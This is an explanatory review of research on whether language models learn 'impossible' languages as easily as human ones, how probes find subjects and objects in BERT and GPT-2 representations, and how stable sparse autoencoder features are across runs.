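Bowers and Mitchell (2025) respond to the 2024 study in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*. They argue that the languages GPT-2 learned badly are merely random or more complex. NondeterministicShuffle has no word order to learn, and DeterministicShuffle amounts to a different language for each sentence length. They add that any learner that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others, so GPT-2's failures prove little. They consider it more important that GPT-2 learned several impossible languages almost as easily as English.

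The charge of randomness applies to only one of the languages. Every other rule in the table is reversible, so each control sentence *s* has exactly one counterpart *f(s)*, which occurs just as often. A perfect predictor would therefore give the two the same probability:

$$p_{\text{altered}}(f(s)) = p_{\text{control}}(s)$$

The original and altered sentences also have the same number of pieces, so a perfect predictor would have the same perplexity on both. Any difference in a trained model's perplexity must therefore come from the model and its limited training.

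Complexity is a better objection, but it doesn't account for every case. It explains DeterministicShuffle well, especially since GPT-2 has no access to a sentence's length until the sentence ends. But EvenOddShuffle has a single short rule, and its perplexity in the later GPT-2 run was 30% above that of English. Locality explains this more naturally, because the rule moves neighbouring tokens about half a sentence apart.

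Futrell and Mahowald, who co-authored the 2024 study, reply that all the impossible languages were harder than English, and that a model can be informative without being limited to human languages. Both sides describe the results accurately but disagree about whether a small difference is enough. The difference refutes "equal facility", but it falls well short of the sharp boundary that Chomsky's theory predicts.

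### Counting words and counting phrases

The hop languages matter most to linguists because they are closest to real languages, and they have also drawn the most damaging criticism. Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, points out that NoHop puts the marker next to the verb while WordHop puts it four words away. The experiment therefore compares a rule that places the marker at a distance by counting words with a rule that involves no distance.

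Human languages have many links between words that are far apart, but the distance depends on constituents, the phrases that make up a sentence. In English questions, for example, speakers move the auxiliary of the main clause, which is the sixth word of "The dog in the corner will bark" but the eighth of "The dog that will chase the cat will bark". No rule of the form "move the *n*th word" works for both. Linguists say that people find phrase-based rules natural and counting rules unnatural. To test whether a model shows the same asymmetry, an experimenter has to compare the two kinds of rule.

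Hunter proposes a new language to set against WordHop, in which the marker comes at the end of the phrase that follows the verb, often its object:

- Counting: `He clean it with a big S red broom`
- Phrase-based: `He clean it S with a big red broom`

Linguists disagree about where some of these phrases end, and the phrases would be hard to find automatically. A second proposal avoids most of that problem by keeping NoHop and comparing it with a language whose marker is placed by counting four words from where an auxiliary such as "will" would stand. But the marker in NoHop always follows a verb, which makes it easier to predict for reasons unrelated to phrases.

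In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, Kallini and Potts (2025) welcome these pairs as new test cases and do not dispute the criticism. The surprisal results thus show that GPT-2 learns a nearby marker more easily than a distant one, but not whether counting itself makes a language harder for it to learn.

Leivada and colleagues also question surprisal as a measure of grammar. They gave eight existing models sentences that ended normally ("a glass of cold water"), ungrammatically ("a glass of water cold") or absurdly ("a glass of cold laptops"). In every model, the absurd endings raised surprisal more than the ungrammatical ones. Surprisal alone therefore cannot identify an ungrammatical sentence. This problem affects the hop experiment less, because its languages use the same sentences and differ only in where the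 marker goes.

### Other languages

The 2024 study used only English. In *Anything Goes?*, Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) first repeated the English experiment with 10 million words and got exactly the same ranking. They then trained GPT-2-small networks on translations of the same sentences in 12 languages. Each real language had lower average perplexity than all its shuffled and reversed versions, except Italian. Swapping every two neighbouring tokens in Italian gave slightly lower perplexity, but the difference was well within chance.

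Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, got a very different result. They tested English and eight other languages (Danish, Finnish, French, German, Greek, Hebrew, Italian and Russian), and altered each in six ways. The real language was easier than the altered version in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. It was easier in eight of nine languages when the alteration swapped neighbouring words, but in only two of nine when it reversed the whole sentence, and two of nine when it swapped the first and third words. For the other three alterations, which included shuffling the whole sentence, the real language was easier in 16 of 27 comparisons.

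Locality predicts some of this, since reversal and a single swap leave most neighbours together. It does not predict such a weak effect from shuffling whole sentences. The training setup may be responsible. Ziv and colleagues used Wikipedia text, split it at spaces instead of into word pieces, and left out the usual gradual increase in learning rate at the start of training. They also report about 81 hours of computing at roughly an hour per network, enough for only one run on each of their 81 datasets. They accept that the setup could have affected the results, but argue that a measure of human-like bias should not be so sensitive to it. That is a fair point, and it also weakens any conclusion drawn from a single setup, including theirs.

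Both teams also found that not every real language is easier than every impossible one. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexity than English shuffled in blocks of three. Comparing different languages is a much less useful test, because real languages differ in perplexity for many reasons. Comparing a language with an altered version of itself controls for most of them.

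In *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?*, Xu, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) studied languages that are unlikely rather than impossible. For example, languages that put the verb before the object, as English does, nearly always put words like "in" before the noun. The researchers reversed one such pattern at a time in English and in Japanese, where the usual orders are the opposite. Models often learned the altered languages more slowly but reached similar final scores on some tests. In laboratory studies, people also learn the common combinations more easily. However, some of the models' difficulty may have come from mistakes made by the software that rewrote the sentences. For one English pattern, only 59% of its changes were correct.

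### Do larger models lose the difficulty?

Jia and colleagues argue that the difficulty decreases as models get larger. They compared GPT-2 with two Llama 3.2 models from Meta and five Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, with up to 14 billion parameters. The table shows how much higher perplexity was on each impossible language than on its control.

| Language | GPT-2 (0.1 billion) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
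|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvenOddShuffle | 30.3% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 10.1% |
| DeterministicShuffle | 58.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 17.0% |
| NondeterministicShuffle | 83.9% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.3% |
| PartialReverse | 9.9% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 2.9% |
| WordHop | 32.9% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 1.2% |

They conclude that large models rely more on meaning than on grammar, and so can master any language from which the original meaning can be recovered. That would explain why only random shuffling, which destroys information, stays so hard.

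The experiment does not isolate the effect of size, though, and prior training probably matters more here. The Llama and Qwen models had already trained on about 9 trillion and 18 trillion tokens of ordinary text before they were trained on an impossible language. They could already model English and only had to learn how to undo a transformation. The smallest Qwen model has smaller gaps than a Llama model six times its size on every language in the table. Within the Qwen family, the gap for DeterministicShuffle stays at about 22% from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and falls only at 14 billion.

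Whether the gap for DeterministicShuffle shrinks also depends on the measure. If the gap is calculated from average surprisal, which is the logarithm of perplexity, DeterministicShuffle is 15% worse than English for GPT-2 and 17% worse for the largest Qwen model, so the gap has not shrunk. The gap for WordHop shrinks on both measures.

If large models trained from scratch learned every reversible language as well as English, Chomsky's claim would be roughly right about those models. Small models could still be informative. A perfect predictor would do equally well on every reversible language, and a more powerful learner should come closer to that ideal. Any advantage for English would then come from limited capacity or limited data, and children have both limits. Small models would therefore be better than large ones for studying learning speed under those limits.

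### What would settle the question

Kallini and Potts propose a research programme in four phases:

1. Collect clear examples of possible and impossible languages.
2. Train models on pairs that differ as little as possible.
3. Work out the models' biases and connect them to human ones through linking hypotheses.
4. Build new models that separate the possible from the impossible more sharply, then return to phase 2.

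A linking hypothesis is an explicit claim about which feature of a model corresponds to which feature of human cognition. The authors use memory as an example. Current models have, in effect, perfect recall over long stretches of text, so they suggest restricting it and seeing whether the model's preferences become more human. This would directly address the objection about memory. But the approach risks being circular. If researchers adjust a model until it rejects the languages on their list, they have learned little unless it also gives the right answer on languages they kept aside.

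A decisive experiment on the dispute over counting would compare the two rules in the broom example. Researchers would train models from scratch on each rule, in several languages and sizes, with several tokenizers and many runs. Both rules would need the same average distance between verb and marker and the same rate of errors in the altered text. Researchers would mainly measure how quickly each model learns to predict the marker in sentences where the two rules place it differently. If the phrase-based rule were reliably easier to learn, GPT-2 and similar models would share the asymmetry that linguists attribute to people. If the two rules were equally easy, Chomsky's claim would hold for the kind of rule he cares about most.

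People would need to learn the same two rules. Hunter notes that adults may master a counting rule in the laboratory by treating it as a puzzle, so final accuracy could hide the difference. The comparison would have to include how fast they learn and, if possible, which brain regions they use.

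## What models represent about grammar

A network that predicts words well might have a category of grammatical subject, or it might only have learned that chefs, not onions, usually do the chopping. Both kinds of knowledge help with prediction, so fluent output doesn't show which the network has learned. Papadimitriou tries to distinguish them by examining the vectors inside the network. If a researcher finds a grammatical category there, a harder question is whether the network uses it.

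### Subjects and objects in multilingual BERT

Researchers usually study what a model represents with a probe, a small classifier that learns to read one property from the model's vectors. In *Deep Subjecthood* (2021), Papadimitriou, Futrell and colleagues trained probes to tell subjects from objects in multilingual BERT, the network also used in the accent study. They ran annotated sentences in 24 languages through the network and collected the vectors of 1,012 subjects and 1,012 objects per language, all from transitive clauses (those with both a subject and an object, such as "The lawyer chased the dog"). They trained a separate probe for each language and each of the network's 13 layers. For most languages, accuracy passed 90% somewhere in layers 7 to 10.

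The team then tested the probes on nouns they had not trained them on, the subjects of intransitive clauses (clauses without an object). English treats "the glass" in "The glass broke" like "Isabel" in "Isabel broke the glass", by putting it before the verb. English pronouns follow the same grouping, as in "she laughed" rather than "her laughed". Linguists call languages with this grouping nominative. In an ergative language such as Basque, "the glass" has the same case in both sentences, and "Isabel" takes a different one. Hindi and Urdu are split-ergative, meaning they follow the ergative pattern in only part of their grammar.

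Nominative and ergative languages both distinguish subjects from objects in transitive clauses, so training on these clauses did not determine how a probe would label the glass in "The glass broke". Probes for most languages labelled such nouns as subjects. Probes for Basque, Hindi and Urdu did so less often, but did not follow a fully ergative pattern. The team suspects that the many nominative languages in multilingual BERT's training text influenced how the model encodes the others.

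A simpler possible explanation for the Basque result is that the probe merely learned to detect the case ending on objects, which would make it label "the glass" as an object in both sentences. The team partly addressed this in a second experiment by applying each probe, without further training, to the other 23 languages. Average accuracy at separating transitive subjects from objects was 82.61% in layer 10, and several pairs of languages exceeded 90%. Probes trained on the three ergative and split-ergative languages were also more likely to label intransitive subjects as objects in other languages, where Basque endings do not occur.

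That last difference was modest, about 0.11 on a probability scale from 0 to 1, and is based on three languages. Finnish and Estonian, which are not ergative, also leaned somewhat towards the ergative pattern in the first experiment. The study therefore gives strong evidence that multilingual BERT encodes the difference between subjects and objects similarly across languages, and weaker evidence that it encodes which type each language belongs to.

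The probes gave ambiguous results for subjects of passive clauses, such as the lawyer in "The lawyer was chased by a cat", even in layers where they separated other subjects from objects well. Among nouns with the same grammatical role, being animate raised the probability of a "subject" label by 16%, and having nominative or ergative case, the cases typical of subjects, raised it by 15%.

### "The onion chopped the chef"

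These effects suggest that the probes may have relied mostly on meaning. In ordinary sentences, the words alone usually show who did what. In experiments in English and Russian, people could guess which of two nouns was the subject without seeing the word order. A probe could do the same and score well without any information about grammar.

Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022), in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order*, therefore looked at sentences in which word order matters. They trained probes on BERT's and GPT-2's representations of English sentences, and divided the test nouns by whether each noun's role matched what the word alone would suggest. To find the role suggested by the word alone, they applied a probe to the noun's vector before the first layer, where it does not yet include any context. If the probe gave "chef" more than a 50% chance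 of being a subject, they counted it as a typical subject.

When a noun was in its typical role, the probes were accurate at every layer. When it was in the other role, the early layers reflected the word's meaning, so the probes misclassified it. The probes became accurate on these nouns only after the middle layers. Typical cases are far more common, so average accuracy was high throughout and would have hidden this change.

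The team then swapped the subject and object in real sentences, turning "The chef chopped the onion", for example, into "The onion chopped the chef". Both versions contain the same words, so only word order distinguishes subject from object. The same probes, trained on ordinary sentences, classified the nouns in both versions with high accuracy in the later layers, showing that word order had changed the nouns' vectors.

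Papadimitriou and colleagues also checked whether the probes had only learned that the subject comes earlier in the sentence. They trained and tested probes on sentences whose words they had scrambled slightly, moving none by more than two places. Accuracy fell to near chance for nouns in untypical roles, so rough position was not enough to identify those nouns' roles. But in a clause as short as "The onion chopped the chef", moves of two places can reverse the order of the nouns, and the scrambled words then no longer show which noun was the subject. A phrase such as "the chef that the onion chopped", where the object comes first, would be a more direct test.

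### Is a subject a matter of degree?

Linguists disagree about whether "subject" is a discrete category or a prototype with better and worse examples. Bernard Comrie, for instance, describes the typical subject as both the one who acts and the topic of the sentence. By that standard, "he" in "He kicked the ball" is a better subject than "the lake" in "The lake, which Jack Frost visited, froze".

In her 2023 talk, Papadimitriou concluded that language models combine a grammatical distinction that can override meaning with differences in how typical a subject is. The swapped sentences are evidence of the distinction, and the effects of animacy and the passive are evidence of the differences in typicality. She proposed that a language model's high-dimensional space offers a way to represent both at once. This is her fullest example of using a model to show a linguistic process at work.

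The evidence for the grammatical half of this conclusion is stronger. A probe gives every noun a probability, so its output is graded however the network represents grammatical role. Animate nouns are also more often subjects in the probe's training sentences, so using animacy improves its predictions if the vectors contain it. The network itself might keep animacy and grammatical role separate, with the probe combining them. Training a probe on equal numbers of animate and inanimate nouns in each role would help show whether the network or the probe combines them.

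### How grammar gets into the vocabulary

The 2022 experiments show that a word's vector contains some information about its grammatical role even before the network has processed any context. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training*, studied when these vocabulary vectors become organised. They analysed 153 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training) of Pythia 12B and 186 of OLMo 7B.

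Their method, representational similarity analysis, comes from neuroscience. It compares two descriptions of the same items by comparing the distances within each:

1. Take the vectors of a set of words and calculate the distance between every pair.
2. Make a second table of distances from linguistic annotations. For part of speech, two nouns have distance 0, and a noun and a verb have distance 1.
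3. Calculate how closely the two tables agree on which pairs are near and which are far, using a rank correlation called Kendall's τ.
4. Repeat for every checkpoint.

In Pythia, the correlations with part of speech, dictionary tags such as "transitive", and verb classes all peaked about 15% of the way through training and then settled at a lower level. Agreement with human ratings of word similarity approached its final level within 10,000 steps, about 7% of training. OLMo gave similar results, except that its correlation with part of speech kept rising. A measure that combined part of speech with dictionary tags also rose more steadily, and it had the strongest correlation of all the grammatical measures. The early peak may therefore reflect the simplicity of the individual measures more than the point at which grammatical learning ends.

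The vectors also kept moving long after the peak. Between 20,000 steps and the end of training, the pairs that moved closest together were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals.

Frequent words settled first. By the end of training, the 100 most frequent had lost all trace of their random starting positions, while less frequent words retained some. This was because frequent words appeared so often, even though each appearance changed them less than it changed a rare word. Grammatical words such as "the" also settled earlier than words such as "cat", but they are also very frequent, so Papadimitriou and Prince could not tell whether frequency or grammatical function was responsible.

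### Does the model use what a probe finds?

Critics of probing object that a powerful probe may work out the category itself from superficial clues. In *Deep Subjecthood*, Papadimitriou and colleagues respond that they tested their probes on clauses and languages the probes had not been trained on, where such shortcuts are less likely to work. The critics' second, more serious objection is that information can be present in a vector without affecting anything the model does. Even a perfectly accurate probe cannot rule this out.

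A researcher can test whether a model uses the information in a vector by changing the vector and observing the output, as Papadimitriou and her co-authors did with singular and plural subjects in the impossible-language study. Her studies of subjecthood don't include a comparable test. One could shift the vector of "onion" towards those of objects and see whether the model changes its predictions about who did the chopping.

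*Deep Subjecthood* and the vocabulary study only find correlations. The 2022 study swaps the nouns in the input, so it shows that word order affects the vectors, but not that the vectors affect the output. Her experiments with altered training show that the changes affect what a model learns, but they do not identify which representations are responsible. In *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (2025), Papadimitriou and her co-authors measured how much pairs of inputs jointly influence a model's output beyond their separate effects. They found that this joint influence correlates with grammatical closeness in models that predict text from left to right.

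A model can contain grammatical information that does not yet show in its predictions. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied the output matrix, the last set of weights in a model, which turns its final vector into a score for each possible next word. After 1,000 steps of training, Pythia 1B continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". When the team passed the same vector through the output matrix from the end of training, "are" scored higher than "is". The vector already contained the information that the subject was plural, but the earlier output matrix had not yet learned to use it.

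He and colleagues also trained small models that differed only in how fast the output matrix learned. When it learned faster, the gap closed sooner, and the models' final performance changed little. Their result means that a probe can find a category at a different point in training from when the model's predictions reflect it. It does not mean that finished models ignore subjecthood, because it concerns an early stage of training.

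The same issue affects a new argument about whether language models distinguish grammatical sentences from merely likely ones. The linguist Roni Katzir has called this distinction "entirely foreign" to them. Leivada and colleagues found that absurd endings raised surprisal more than ungrammatical ones, which seemed to support Katzir. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the distinction in the models' vectors instead of their probabilities.

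They took 50,000 English sentences and damaged a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a simple linear probe to tell the originals from the damaged copies. On three standard tests of English grammar, the probe separated good sentences from bad ones better than the models' own probabilities did. On pairs of grammatical sentences that differed only in plausibility, it did worse. This suggests that the probe was detecting grammar and not just strangeness.

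The English probe also worked in other languages. With Google's Gemma 2 9B, it gave a randomly chosen acceptable Swedish sentence a higher score than an unacceptable one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for probability and 50% for guessing. But on closely matched pairs of Dutch sentences, probability did better in all four models that the team tested on other languages.

Wang and colleagues have good evidence against Katzir's strong claim, because the models' vectors contain information about grammaticality that is partly independent of likelihood. But the researchers trained the probe to detect grammaticality using sentences they had labelled. They did not alter the vectors, so it remains unknown whether the models use this information when predicting words.

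### Finding directions without choosing them first

A probe can find only a category that a researcher has already thought of. This is a drawback for Papadimitriou, who wants models to suggest new hypotheses. Sparse autoencoders offer a way around it. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large set of directions and rebuilds each of a model's vectors from a few of them:

$$\mathbf{h} \approx z_1\mathbf{d}_1 + z_2\mathbf{d}_2 + \dots + z_n\mathbf{d}_n, \qquad \text{with most } z_i = 0$$

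Here **h** is the model's vector, each **d** is a direction, and each *z* is the strength of the corresponding direction. Researchers interpret a direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. If those inputs all show something red, for example, researchers might label the direction "red".

The weakness of the method is that a second run on the same data, with different random starting values, can produce a different set of directions. To measure this, researchers pair up the directions from two runs as well as possible and average the similarity of the pairs:

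$$\text{stability} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos\bigl(\mathbf{d}_i,\ \mathbf{d}'_{\pi(i)}\bigr)$$

where π is a way of pairing them. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

*Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) applies sparse autoencoders to four models that place images and captions in one shared space. For one of the models, SigLIP 2, the team trained five autoencoders with 4,096 directions each. Stability across the five was only 0.16 overall, but it was 0.92 for the 512 directions that accounted for about 99% of the reconstruction of the vectors. Common directions, for things like "red" or "two women", reappeared in every run. Directions for rarer things, such as yaks, made sense on inspection but did not reliably reappear.

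If a direction appears in only one run, a researcher who uses it to explain the model may be describing an accident of the autoencoder's training rather than a fact about the model. This can happen even when the direction has a convincing label, as in the yak example. Rare categories are the most likely to be affected, which is a problem for linguists who study unusual constructions.

The autoencoder can also make the image-caption models seem to separate images from text more than they do. Nearly all the heavily used directions responded only to images or only to text, but many of these directions were nearly unrelated to the difference between the two. The autoencoder keeps only the strongest directions for each input, so a small advantage for one kind of input can make a direction appear exclusive to it. Papadimitriou and colleagues also found pairs of image and text directions that point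 in similar ways and activate together on matching images and captions. For example, they matched a direction for pictures of surfboards with several for related descriptions.

Papadimitriou also co-authored *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a way to make autoencoders more stable from one run to the next. In the vision models studied, a standard autoencoder had a stability of 0.54. In one example, the second most important direction for recognising rabbits in one run had no real counterpart in another. A standard autoencoder can place its directions anywhere in the space, but the new version has to build each one as a weighted average of real data points, with only a small deviation allowed. The team first condensed the data into 32,000 representative points and built the directions from those. Stability rose to 0.93, with almost no loss of accuracy in rebuilding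 the vectors.

Some of this improvement comes from the method's design, because runs that draw on the same points have less freedom to differ. Directions could also be stable but wrong, so Fel and colleagues tested the method on collages of known objects, such as different gems, to see whether each object got its own direction. With the vision model DINOv2, directions from the new method identified the objects with 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for a standard autoencoder. Fel and colleagues did not test the method on language.

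Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) have since studied instability in language models. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, they trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a direction from one run had a close match in about 75% of the others, but most directions reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The unstable directions tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while the stable ones more often corresponded to phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings, which is encouraging for the study of grammar.

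Gerasimov and colleagues also removed directions and measured the effect on GPT-2's predictions, an intervention that probing lacks. Removing stable directions damaged the predictions much more than removing unstable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable directions. Together, the unstable directions covered much the same region of the space in every run, so they were not pure noise, but each run divided the region differently. For categories that keep changing between runs, this result suggests comparing whole regions instead of looking for a single direction to label.
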